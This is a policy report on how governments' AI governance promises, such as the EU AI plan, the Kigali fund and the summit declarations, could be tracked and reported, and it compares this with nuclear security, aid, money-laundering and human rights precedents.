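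Tech Labari argues that the next phase is more about carrying out strategies than drafting them, and calls for public monitoring so that others can verify progress. This is good advice for countries that have a strategy. In the other 34, the lack of one may only mean that the government has few officials who could write it. A reviewer would need to know whether this is the case before treating the missing strategy as a broken promise.

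### The fund announced in Kigali

At a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, African governments announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. It is unclear how much has since been committed or paid. The total is very large compared with the European Commission's proposal to spend at least €1 billion a year on AI from its two main programmes.

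In the EU, announced totals have been a poor guide to actual AI funding. The Commission's 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion for facilities where companies could test AI, but the Commission had committed only €110.8 million by the time of the audit. An EU investment scheme for companies working on AI and blockchain came closer to its target. It began with €100 million in public guarantees, and private investors were expected to help bring the total to about €1.3 billion over ten years. By the end of 2022, investors had paid out around €394 million, or 30% of that total.

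A public account of the Kigali fund would need at least three figures for each contributor: the amounts announced, committed in a signed agreement and paid. It would also have to exclude programmes that donors had already started and loans that banks would have made anyway.

### ASEAN's guide

ASEAN coordinates its members' AI policies more lightly than the EU or the African Union does. Its digital ministers endorsed the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added a guide on generative AI in 2025. The 2024 guide is voluntary and offers companies and governments principles, such as transparency and fairness, and examples of good practice.

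Governments did not promise to do anything by a particular date, so an auditor could not find that one of them was late. This may suit a region whose members range from Singapore, which already tests AI systems, to countries with very few AI specialists. The guide could still be effective if officials borrow from it when they write their own rules. Finding out would require asking those officials or comparing their rules with the guide.

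### The same problem inside one government

A national government has authority over its agencies that no regional organisation has over its members, but it can still lose track of whether they follow its instructions. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), examined 45 requirements that two executive orders and the AI in Government Act placed on American federal bodies in 2019 and 2020. They could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of these requirements from public information.

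One requirement was that agencies publish lists of how they used AI. Nearly half of the agencies the researchers examined had not done so, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers blamed a shortage of administrative capacity. Like the Toronto scores for G7 promises, their figures may miss work that nobody published.

In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 23 of the largest civilian agencies. Twenty had compiled lists of their AI uses, with about 1,200 current and planned uses between them. This looks much better than the earlier result, but the researchers had checked sooner and included many small agencies. GAO also examined the lists' contents and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies, which a check of only whether the lists existed would have missed.

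GAO also found that the White House budget office had not issued AI guidance that the Act required it to issue by 2021. The office published the guidance in March 2024. Several agencies' duties depended on it, so part of the delay was not their fault.

In September 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the responsible agencies had fully implemented 13 requirements that an October 2023 executive order had set for managing AI and hiring specialists. Four months later President Trump revoked the order. Agencies could keep the specialists they had hired, but they no longer had to follow the rest of the order.

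### What auditors can add, and where they get stuck

The EU's auditors found a research project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars whose plan for using its results grew from about eight pages to 47, and then to 117. The project led to no commercial product or service, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work, though someone who saw only the paperwork could easily have thought it was going well.

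The auditors also randomly sampled 20 of the 155 companies that had received money from the AI and blockchain scheme. Six showed good evidence of innovation in either technology, twelve showed little or none, and two had dissolved. The auditors needed only a list of recipients and the companies' own websites for this check, so a progress report that named the recipients would let journalists and researchers do the same.

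Access to documents is less useful when nobody has kept the right records. Five of the 11 countries that answered EUROSAI's question had a clearly defined AI budget, close to the share the OECD found in the EU. Elsewhere, ministries pay for AI out of general budgets for research or digital services. An auditor in one of those countries would have to reconstruct the total, as the EU's auditors did by searching project titles, and would probably face a similar dispute over the figure.

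Accountability also depends on the auditors' legal mandate. The European Court of Auditors addressed all its recommendations to the Commission. It could report that Bulgaria had no strategy, but the plan placed no obligation on Bulgaria that the Court could enforce or find breached. National audit offices can examine their own governments, and EUROSAI's shared list of more than 92 questions shows that they can do so together. However, some offices could not get answers to every question, and several had not confirmed by March 2026 that they would publish a separate national report.

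Money seems to have helped more than law in these cases. The Commission had a budget for AI research in 2018–2020 and spent €1.4 billion of the promised €1.5 billion. Its annual monitoring of the plan lapsed, as it had neither a binding duty to do it nor a system for doing it. American agencies had binding duties, but many lacked the staff to carry them out. This fits the record of the AI summits, with the same caveat that governments tend to fund promises they already care about. Law still affects what happens after a failure. Congress could question an agency about an inventory required by statute, while a national parliament in Europe could only ask why its government had ignored a recommendation.

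Audits also take a long time. The EU's auditors published their findings in May 2024, more than five years after the first plan, and many of their spending figures ran only to the end of 2022. By then the Commission could reply that generative AI had made the plan's main target obsolete.

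## Proposals for required follow-up reports and a shared structure

No government has to report to the next AI summit on what it did about the promises it made at the last one. Researchers, UN officials and a non-profit have proposed ways to change this, but governments had not adopted any of them by December 2026. Some proposals would need only a decision by the next summit's host, while others would need a treaty or a new UN mandate.

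### Progress reports and meetings between summits

Before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues argued that the credibility of the summit series depended on keeping the safety promises from Bletchley and Seoul. They wanted participants to give progress updates in Paris.

A minister giving a spoken update can talk only about what went well, so a required report would have to be written and cover every promise the government had signed, including those it had done nothing about. Each government would send its report before the summit, and the host would publish the reports along with a list of governments that had not sent one. A deadline at the end of April would give people about seven weeks to read the reports before the Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027. The reports would also be ready for the UN's Global Dialogue in New York in May. The Swiss hosts can invite governments to report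 but can't require it, because the New Delhi Declaration has no clause on reports.

In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed that ministers and technical experts hold smaller meetings between the annual summits to discuss new developments in AI, prepare the next summit and track progress on earlier commitments. Such a meeting in late 2024 might have revealed, while there was still time to appoint someone, that nobody was drafting the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers wanted before the Paris summit. The case for an interim meeting is stronger now than when the memo came out, because the New Delhi and Geneva summits are 16 months apart.

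The memo would restrict part of this work to a core group of countries, chosen by criteria such as their AI capabilities or their authority over leading developers. It would add the leading AI companies to this group, possibly as observers. This makes sense for technical talks on advanced AI, but most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration would probably be excluded when the group reviewed progress. The companies would be present even when it reviewed their own promises. Publishing the written reports would partly make up for this, since anyone could then compare them with the core group's conclusions.

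### A secretariat that outlasts each summit

Someone has to collect the reports and remember what the promises meant. Velasco and colleagues considered three kinds of secretariat:

- The host does the work with a small working group, much as happens now.
- A small core team stays on from one summit to the next, and each host adds its own people.
- An international organisation houses a formal secretariat that is fully independent of the host.

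They preferred the core team because it would preserve some institutional memory without creating a large bureaucracy and could grow later. They also proposed a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together. Countries would bid to host, and the core team would choose among them two years in advance.

Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Velasco and colleagues renewed their case for a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. The hosts are now known through 2028, which removes one obstacle. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could now form a troika and each lend it two or three officials.

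A core team could keep the list of promises, but the memo gives each host the final say over what its summit produces. A host that wants good headlines has little reason to open with a list of unkept promises, and the previous host may also object, because many of them would have been made at its summit. The core team would therefore need standing permission to publish the list without asking the host.

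### An independent public register

A register kept by outsiders would not need any government's consent. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, promised something similar in *Building Momentum*, a blog post written just after the New Delhi summit. It pledged to track progress on past and future summit commitments so that it could state what participants had agreed at each of the four summits and exactly how far they had carried it out.

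The Global AI Progress Hub, which Partnership on AI launched in Geneva that July, was somewhat different. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the hub as a public tracker where organisations can share their actions and progress. Partnership on AI presented it and a companion tool as a way to address whether commitments lead to real progress. But an organisation that enters its own actions can leave out the promises it has neglected. A register of summit promises would list the text of each promise and show a blank where nobody had reported anything.

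It is unclear whether the Partnership has published a record of the summit commitments themselves. Its pledge specifies who is responsible and what they will publish but gives no publication date, so nobody can call it late. Technology companies helped found the Partnership, which is also a reason for someone else to check its entries on companies.

The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul safety frameworks shows that a small group can monitor one promise made by 16 companies. A register of governments' promises would be far larger and would depend on public evidence, as the Toronto compliance scores do. Its main advantage is that it could list a major power's promises even if that power refused to report.

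### A common baseline at the UN

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the safety discussions at the UN's Global Dialogue. Their piece, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), calls on the UN to develop a "common reference baseline" for safety. The baseline would draw on international human rights law and existing texts, including the OECD's AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation, the G7's Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and technical standards. Each country could then see what the existing rules have in common and decide what to build first.

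In reporting, the baseline would serve mainly as a numbered list. An official who had reported on testing to one body could cite the same item number in a report to another, and readers could find every country's entry on that item. The drafters would have to separate governments' duties from companies', because the OECD and UNESCO texts are mainly for governments, whereas the Seoul and Hiroshima texts are for AI developers. Governments would still need a separate record of what each had promised, since a country may have signed only some of the texts.

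Finlay and Bogantes Zamora say the UN could take this step immediately, with no downside. The UN has not agreed to it, and the Dialogue has only one more session under its current mandate. A simple table of the existing texts would have the best chance of being finished by May, because diplomats would have no new wording to negotiate.

### Public assessment of what states have done

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, makes the most far-reaching proposal. Governments would report regularly on their responsibilities, and an international mechanism would regularly and publicly assess their commitments. The assessments would cover whether countries follow agreed rules, carry out policies and deliver development assistance. The mechanism would also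 assess international organisations, which few other proposals cover.

Countries' results would affect their international reputation, partly to discourage them from leaving agreements when it suits them. Duties would vary with countries' level of development. The group would like the UN General Assembly to give a new platform its mandate, and would like conventions to make some of the duties binding later. Its models include the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews and the UN's human rights reviews. The paper's summary of recommendations lists what the mechanism should track and which systems it could copy, but does not specify an assessor, form or deadline.

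Governments could object to outsiders judging their domestic policies. This objection has some force against a general score for how well a country governs AI, because the assessor has to decide what good governance is. It is much weaker against a check on the government's own public promises. If Brazil promised to open a testing laboratory, asking whether the laboratory is open does not infringe its sovereignty. Governments could withhold sensitive details, such as those about security testing, as long as they said they were doing so.

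The paper was a project of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese state institutes. It is encouraging that they support public assessment of states, but this doesn't commit China's government to accept an assessment of China. The United States would also have obvious reasons to distrust a system that began this way.

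### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, separate from the series that continues in Geneva. Xinhua's Chinese-language report put attendance at more than 250, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and that military AI was off the agenda.

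The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Both goals are reasonable, but asking four kinds of institution to "invest more" makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible, and a foundation could count almost any new grant as a response.

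António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, lists what he wanted in it:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar ways of testing AI systems
- explicit standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of openness
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies
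- help for countries to carry all this out

It is unclear what governments would have to do to meet his request. Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, but allAfrica quotes the call from Bridgetown as asking governments to "begin discussions" on one. By November 2027, governments could have begun discussions without having developed a framework. The G20 members that all scored 100% for holding discussions on AI governance would easily meet the less demanding version of the request.

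Reports differ on what the independent oversight would cover. In UN News's list it applies to advanced AI models, so the overseer would examine what developers had built. Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes a credible, independent oversight mechanism supporting the whole framework, which could extend to what governments do. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in Global Issues that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries can use to build their own arrangements for AI safety. The finished framework would include a reporting duty only if governments added one.

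Parts of Guterres's request would still help with scattered records. He asked for comparable evaluations, common terminology and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. If governments defined their terms the same way, they could at least add up their figures.

His term ends on 31 December 2026, about 11 months before the one-year deadline, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it. The Dialogue's session in New York in May, almost exactly halfway through that year, would be a good time to ask which governments have started work and who is writing the text.

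By then, governments had two other new texts to track. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed a call for control of the most advanced AI models. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had issued it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. Three days earlier, Global Issues had reported 17 states and 10 developers as signatories to what appears to be the same text, so a register would need to record who signed and when.

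The table sets out how much of each proposal was in place by December 2026.

| Proposal | Who made it | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reports before each summit | A stricter form of the updates that Dennis and colleagues wanted | No duty on governments | A deadline and a recipient |
| Review meetings between summits | Velasco and colleagues | Technical meetings of the AI institutes | A meeting that reviews governments' promises |
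| Semi-permanent secretariat | Velasco and colleagues | A new team for each summit | Lasting staff and money |
| Troika of hosts | Velasco and colleagues | Known hosts through 2028 | An agreement among them to track promises |
| Public register | Partnership on AI | A hub for organisations' own reports | A confirmed record of summit promises |
| UN reference baseline | Finlay and Bogantes Zamora | The texts it would combine | A UN decision to combine them |
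| Public assessment of states | Zeng and colleagues | Separate indices by researchers | A mandate and an official assessor |
| UN risk framework | Guterres | A call for one | A text, and an overseer |

### What "mandatory" can mean

UNESCO's members have a duty to report on its Recommendation on AI ethics, even though the Recommendation is not binding. There are four main ways to create a similar duty for promises made at summits.

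Summit hosts could invite only governments that had reported on their earlier promises. This needs no treaty, and governments that failed to report would face an immediate consequence. But hosts want broad participation. India's government delayed the release of the New Delhi Declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Hosts are unlikely to turn away the United States or China for failing to report, and enforcing the rule only against small countries would be worse than having no rule.

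A milder condition would be easier to apply to everyone. For example, a government that had not reported could attend but would lose its speaking slot in the main session. A host might find even this too hard to impose on an American president, but it could still include the United States in a published list of missing reports.

Governments could include a clause in the Geneva declaration saying that "each of us will publish a report on these commitments by 30 April 2028". The clause would itself be voluntary, but unlike most of the New Delhi text, it would be easy to check. At Seoul, 16 AI companies accepted a similar deadline, and six fully met it. That was a poor result, but the deadline was still useful because it made clear which companies had failed.

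A major power might refuse to sign a text that requires follow-up reports. The United States has already refused to sign the summit text in Paris. The Daily Tribune reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the New Delhi Declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and saw US support for it as a sign that the industry approved. Hosts already produce several texts at one summit, so they could put the reporting requirement in a separate annex. Governments willing to report could then sign the annex without waiting for the United States or China. The lack of reports from the countries that produce most advanced AI would be a serious gap, but the governments that signed would still report on their own institutes, training programmes and spending.

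A treaty can make reporting legally binding, but it takes time and applies only to those who join. The first reports under the Council of Europe's AI convention are unlikely before 2029. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes attaching a much heavier consequence to the duty. An international agency would monitor how countries regulate advanced AI, and countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips.

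That would matter a great deal to a country that depends on imported chips and much less to the United States, whose export controls the scheme builds on. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. His agency would also check national rules for training advanced models, a narrower task than following up on everything governments promise at summits. Macron's suggestion in Bridgetown to make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call is simpler, but it would put pressure mainly on companies and would not by itself require them to report on those principles.

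A parliament could pass a law requiring its government to present an annual list of every AI commitment it had made abroad and what it had done about each. A single list would cover the G7, UNESCO and the summits, so Canadian MPs would no longer have to compile it themselves. The requirement would continue after the summit series ended, and a government could hardly object on grounds of national sovereignty, since its own parliament would have imposed it. Congress could pass such a law even if the United States signed nothing in Geneva, although the president might veto it.

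The law would bind only the country that passed it and would do little where parliament is weak. It would not guarantee good reports either, as American agencies' faulty AI inventories showed. But those errors were found because Congress had an auditor to check the inventories.

A clause is the quickest of the four to adopt, and a national law is probably the hardest for a government to ignore. They would also work well together, since a government could send the same report to both the summit and parliament.

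### A report form with seven fields

The New Delhi Declaration gives governments very little to report on, so a promise by companies is a better test of a reporting form. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary commitments announced alongside the declaration. In one, AI companies and other organisations agreed to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills, productivity and the economy for governments to use in making policy.

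The middle column below shows how much of the form can be filled in from that wording. The right-hand column is an invented example of one participating company's entry, dated April 2027.

| Field | In the wording of the promise | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text of promise | Generate evidence for policymaking on AI's economic impact | The full wording, with a commitment number |
| Owner | The participating organisations | The company's chief economist |
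| Indicator | None | Countries for which the company has published figures on AI use by occupation: 12 |
| Baseline | None | 4 countries in February 2026 |
| Deadline | None | 20 countries by 21 June 2027 |
| Evidence | None | The published figures and the method behind them |
| Other bodies informed | None | India's IT ministry and the OECD, under the same commitment number |

Readers can now see that the company has added eight of the 16 countries it set out to add, with two months left. The baseline keeps the company from claiming credit for the four countries it already covered before the summit. G7 governments had no such baseline when they reported on their promise to support small firms, and they listed programmes that predated it.

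However, the company chose its own indicator and may have picked an easy one. Readers learn little about jobs from published figures for 20 countries if those figures cover only the company's paying customers. The indicator and the deadline should be public soon after the summit, before anyone knows the results, so that critics can ask for better ones. The form also measures compliance rather than effectiveness. India's IT ministry hoped the evidence would help governments write better strategies, and only those governments can report whether it did.

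The most serious objection to required reports is that governments may promise less, or choose vaguer words, if they know they will have to fill in the form. G20 promises with a specific date tend to get worse Toronto scores than those without, which suggests why governments might do this. A register could reduce the incentive by marking a promise with no indicator or deadline as "cannot be checked" instead of leaving it out or counting any activity as success. Journalists could then report, for example, that three of a summit's 40 promises were checkable.

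Governments would still leave out some promises. Many would be ones they never meant to keep, and losing those would do little harm, but others would be difficult promises worth attempting. The ministers at Seoul might never have mentioned risk thresholds if they had expected to answer for them in Paris, and the OECD's survey of experts might not have happened. To protect such promises, reviewers should judge an honest account of a failed attempt less harshly than no account at all.

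Required reporting should not take people in small states away from work such as responding to computer security incidents. Low-income countries have six teams for this work and high-income countries have 500, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. Governments would report only on promises they had made, which would limit the burden because many have made few. Zeng and colleagues cite a UN count in which 118 of 193 member states had taken no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

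Governments should need no more than a page to report on each promise, and "we did nothing because we have no staff" should be an acceptable answer. That answer would be more useful to a donor than a page of good intentions. Small states could report every two years, to match the new reporting cycle of the UN's information society forum, and larger ones before every summit. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society take part in international meetings on AI. The fund could also pay for help with reports.

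The form would save work only if several bodies accepted it in place of their own, and none has agreed to do so. If the summits introduced it and everyone else kept their existing questionnaires, the objection would be right, because there would be one more form to fill in.

Officials can treat the reports as a formality and fill in all seven fields without doing anything useful. The EU research project on self-driving cars, for example, produced a 117-page plan for using its results but no product. A page limit would help a little, but random checks would help more. A small secretariat could not verify 90 governments' reports, but it could choose nine at random without advance notice, ask for the evidence and publish what it found.

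Officials also have little reason to write careful reports if the intended readers don't read them. The G7 updated its Hiroshima reporting framework for AI companies in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts from their meeting the following month. In Geneva, the hosts could set aside an hour for ministers to question three governments, chosen by lot that morning, about their reports.

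## What follow-up reporting achieved in other fields

Governments have tried follow-up reporting on nuclear security, foreign aid, money laundering, human rights and open government, sometimes in forms very similar to those now proposed for AI. The reports usually made it easier to see which promises governments had kept. It is harder to show whether reporting also led governments to keep more of their promises, and the most direct studies of this question concern money laundering and human rights.

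### Nuclear security summits

The closest precedent for the AI summits is a series of four meetings that President Barack Obama began in 2010 to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear weapon. Leaders of more than 50 countries met in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. The meetings were not based on a treaty and had no permanent institution.

Each summit ended in a communiqué that every participant had to accept. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* describes the communiqués' recommendations as voluntary and caveated, which is also a fair description of the AI summits' declarations. But the organisers also encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action by the leader's own country. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges known as "gift baskets". Any participant could start one without the others'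 agreement, and each had between three and 35 signatories.

In 2010, Ukraine pledged to remove all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, and it did so before conflict broke out over Crimea in 2014. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) points out that the uranium would otherwise have been at greater risk of theft during the fighting.

At an early planning meeting for the 2012 summit, governments rejected a common template for reporting on their pledges, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. More than 90% of them still published progress reports in both 2012 and 2014, and only Egypt submitted none in either year. The reports differed widely in length and content, but many of the 2014 reports were longer and more precise than those from 2012.

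Compliance was initially lower under a binding duty to report in the same field. Parties to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material must inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of the laws they have passed to implement it. Kees Nederlof, a retired ambassador, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that only a small portion of the parties had complied with the original version of this duty. The comparison isn't exact, because the treaty has many more parties than the summits had participants, and some of them have little nuclear material to protect. Still, it suggests that a leader about to face other leaders may be more likely to send a report than a ministry with an open-ended legal obligation. Reporting under the treaty has since improved. *What the data shows* (2026), by NTI, a non-profit that scores countries on nuclear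 security, finds that all but five of the 46 parties with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material have now reported.

### How many nuclear pledges governments kept

Governments kept most of the national pledges they made at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit (NSS). About 60% were complete after one year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011). By March 2012, about 80% of 67 pledges were complete, according to the association's *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*. Cann and colleagues later reported that more than 90% were complete by that month, but out of 60 pledges.

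These last two counts are closer than they look, because 80% of 67 and 90% of 60 are both about 54. The analysts may have changed their minds more about how many promises governments had made than about what governments had done.

Even 80% is impressive for promises that no one could enforce. But the leaders chose their own pledges, and the organisers let them offer actions their countries had "recently completed", so some pledges had already been met when they were made. The 2010 figures also cover only a small share of the more than 935 commitments that Kutchesfahani and colleagues count across the four summits, an average of 18 per country.

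The amount of dangerous material is better evidence than the number of pledges. According to Cann and colleagues, the number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. This comes close to measuring effectiveness, because a country that has no such material left can't have it stolen. The summits were only partly responsible for the decline, since governments had wanted to return much of this material to its suppliers for years and the summits gave them a deadline.

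### What happened when the summits ended

Progress was already slowing before the last summit. Physics Today's *Safeguarding nuclear material may be losing urgency* reports that seven countries got rid of all their weapons-usable material between 2012 and 2014, but only one did so in the following two years. The remaining cases were probably harder. Relations between Russia and the United States had also collapsed, and Russia did not attend the 2016 summit.

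To keep the work going after the summits, leaders approved action plans for five existing organisations and initiatives, including the IAEA and Interpol, and senior officials formed a contact group. Two years later, Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations for the summits, wrote in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that working-level officials often "seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

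Roth (2024) reports in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* that by 2020 the contact group was floundering and looking for new leadership. Many of the action plans were incomplete, and India had never hosted the 2018 summit it had promised on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security were supposed to take over some of the summits' role. They are open to many more countries, but their declarations require consensus. In 2024 the conference failed to agree on one for the first time, because Iran objected to a reference to gender diversity. The IAEA's *ICONS 2024 Co-Presidents' Report* (2024) records that the co-presidents, Australia and Kazakhstan, issued their own statement and asked governments to align themselves with it. Roth thinks this may have been a worthwhile trade, since the statement was more ambitious than a consensus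 text could have been. He is less positive about the pledges governments made at the conference, which were fewer and weaker than at the summits.

NTI (2023) found that nuclear security was regressing for the first time since its index began. In the 2026 edition, the United States lost ten points out of 100, the largest fall of any country between editions, and Russia lost seven. Events other than the end of the summits contributed to this decline. A pandemic interrupted the IAEA's peer reviews of nuclear security, Russia invaded Ukraine, and NTI attributes part of the American decline to executive orders in 2025 that weakened the independence of the country's nuclear regulator. But a series of annual or biennial meetings evidently did not create habits strong enough to survive such shocks.

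### The G8's promise on aid

In July 2005 the leaders of the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) met at Gleneagles in Scotland and stated in their communiqué that aid from the G8 and other donors to all developing countries would rise by around $50 billion a year by 2010, compared with 2004. Half of the increase was for Africa. The promise had an amount, a baseline and a date, and almost no AI summit promise has all three. The OECD was already collecting aid figures from donors under common definitions.

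Official reporting grew slowly. The G8 published reports on health from 2007 to 2009, and in 2009 its leaders asked for a full accountability system. The G8's *Muskoka Accountability Report* (2010) was the first to cover development promises broadly, in nine areas from food to peacekeeping. Experts from every G8 government wrote it together, so the governments were judging themselves, but they relied heavily on OECD data, which outsiders could check.

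The promise did not specify whether the $50 billion was in current dollars or in constant 2004 dollars, which adjust for inflation and changes in exchange rates. This omission became clear when the final figures came in.

| Measure | Increase in yearly aid, 2004–2010 | Shortfall from $50 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current dollars | $48.9 billion | About $1 billion |
| Constant 2004 dollars | About $31 billion | About $19 billion |

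Yearly aid rose from about $79 billion in 2004 to $128 billion in 2010, but the later sum was worth only about $110 billion at 2004 values. Donors had therefore delivered 98% of the promised increase in current dollars, but only 62% after adjusting for the change in the dollar's value.

The G8's *Deauville Accountability Report* (2011) emphasised the increase of $48.9 billion but admitted that governments had not met all their Gleneagles commitments. The Mail & Guardian quoted a passage from it that gave both shortfalls. Oxfam, a development charity, accused the G8 of having "cooked the books". Oxfam had the better case on prices, but it wrote as if the G8 alone should have delivered the $50 billion, although the projection also covered other donors.

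Constant dollars are the more sensible measure, because otherwise inflation alone would fulfil part of the promise. The OECD (2005), whose projection the leaders used, also gave its 2006 forecast "at 2004 prices", although it did not repeat those words for its 2010 figure. The financial crisis explains little of the $19 billion shortfall. According to Devex's *Donors missed 2010 aid targets*, the OECD attributed only a little over $1 billion of it to lower national incomes. Africa did worse than other regions, receiving $11 billion of the promised $25 billion.

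The reports showed fairly precisely how far the donors had fallen short, but no consequence followed. The leaders' 2010 communiqué didn't mention the unmet promise, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Unaccountable G-8* (2010). The next year's report focused on health and food security, which the G7 Research Group considered a step back. The first broad report had also come out in the year the promise fell due, leaving little time to correct course.

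A progress report is more useful if it comes out before the deadline. The G8 had promised at least $60 billion for health between 2008 and 2012, and the Deauville report found that it had paid out more than 40% in the first two of those five years, which was roughly on schedule. The report came out in 2011, so a government that was behind would still have had more than a year to catch up.

Whether donors kept their Gleneagles promise does not settle whether the summit raised aid. The campaign group ONE's *G8's Africa pledge delivered 'historic results' for world's poorest, DATA Report says* (2010) predicted that the G7 would deliver only 61% of its pledge to double aid to sub-Saharan Africa, yet described the increases as historic. Delivering three-fifths of a large promise can do more good than fully keeping a small one. However, the OECD calculated in 2005 that governments' existing announcements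 implied an increase of around $46 billion by 2010, before counting any new commitments from Gleneagles. Governments probably made some of those announcements with the summit in mind, so its contribution lies somewhere between almost none and most of the increase.

### Listing countries that fail on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its recommendations are not binding, but it follows them up more thoroughly than any of the AI bodies do theirs:

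1. A team of specialists, mostly officials from other countries, examines a country's laws and visits to see whether they work in practice.
2. The team writes a report, which governments discuss and then publish.
3. A country with serious weaknesses gets a plan and time to correct them.
4. If the weaknesses are serious enough, FATF puts the country on a public list. The "grey list" is for countries that are working through a plan, and the "black list" is for the worst cases.

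Julia Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that the lists work through banks and investors. They learn from a listing that a country is risky and restrict its access to capital, and its government changes the law to regain that access. Morse links listing to the adoption of laws against terrorist financing. She expects the process to work when the organisation is a credible judge of national policy and the countries it monitors compete for money from the market.

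Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, acknowledge that most observers, both practitioners and scholars, see the lists as the key to FATF's influence. But their own results, like some earlier ones, cast doubt on the idea that markets enforce the standards. The paper was a work in progress, and its alternative explanations were preliminary.

Both may be partly right. A finance minister may change the law because she fears that investors will leave, even if few would have done so. She may also be embarrassed to appear on a list beside North Korea, or be responding to pressure from a larger government. Her motive matters to anyone who wants to copy the system. If fear of losing investors is what changes laws, a list of countries that govern AI badly would need investors or suppliers who care about it, but if embarrassment is enough, a list from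 a credible assessor might work without them.

Both papers are mainly about whether governments respond to the lists. A new law against terrorist financing is a good measure of that response because researchers can look up its date, but it is a much weaker measure of how much dirty money still moves through the country's banks. Listing can also hurt innocent people, such as an exporter whose foreign bank decides that trade with a listed country is no longer worth the trouble.

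### Human rights reports

Countries that join the UN's main human rights treaties must report regularly to a committee of independent experts. The committee reads the report, questions the government's representatives in public and publishes its recommendations, but it cannot impose fines. Campaign groups can send the committee their own "shadow reports", which often cover what the government left out.

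Many people regard self-reporting as a ritual, because a government that tortures prisoners is unlikely to describe the torture accurately. Governments had the same doubts when they negotiated the Convention against Torture in the early 1980s. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) reports that some complained that self-policing by states had not been entirely successful, while others resisted giving a committee extensive powers. Even then, one argument for self-reporting was that it could strengthen accountability at home.

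Creamer and Simmons used original data on governments' reports to the Committee against Torture to test whether self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights outcomes. They describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of this question. They found that taking part in the reporting process was associated with less widespread torture and inhumane treatment.

Their explanation is that the review gives people inside the country information and an occasion to use it, so the committee does not have to frighten governments. Campaigners prepare evidence for the review, journalists cover it, and members of parliament can ask the minister about the recommendations. A legislature that controls the police budget has power over a police chief that a foreign expert in Geneva may lack.

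In Creamer and Simmons, *The Proof is in the Process*, they looked across several treaties and found evidence of four ways in which reporting can lead to better practice:

- Officials who repeatedly discuss the standards with the committee may come to accept them.
- Officials who have to collect the information learn what is going wrong and become better at dealing with it.
- Groups at home use the report and the recommendations to press for change.
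- The committee's comments help to develop the law, including what courts take a right to mean.

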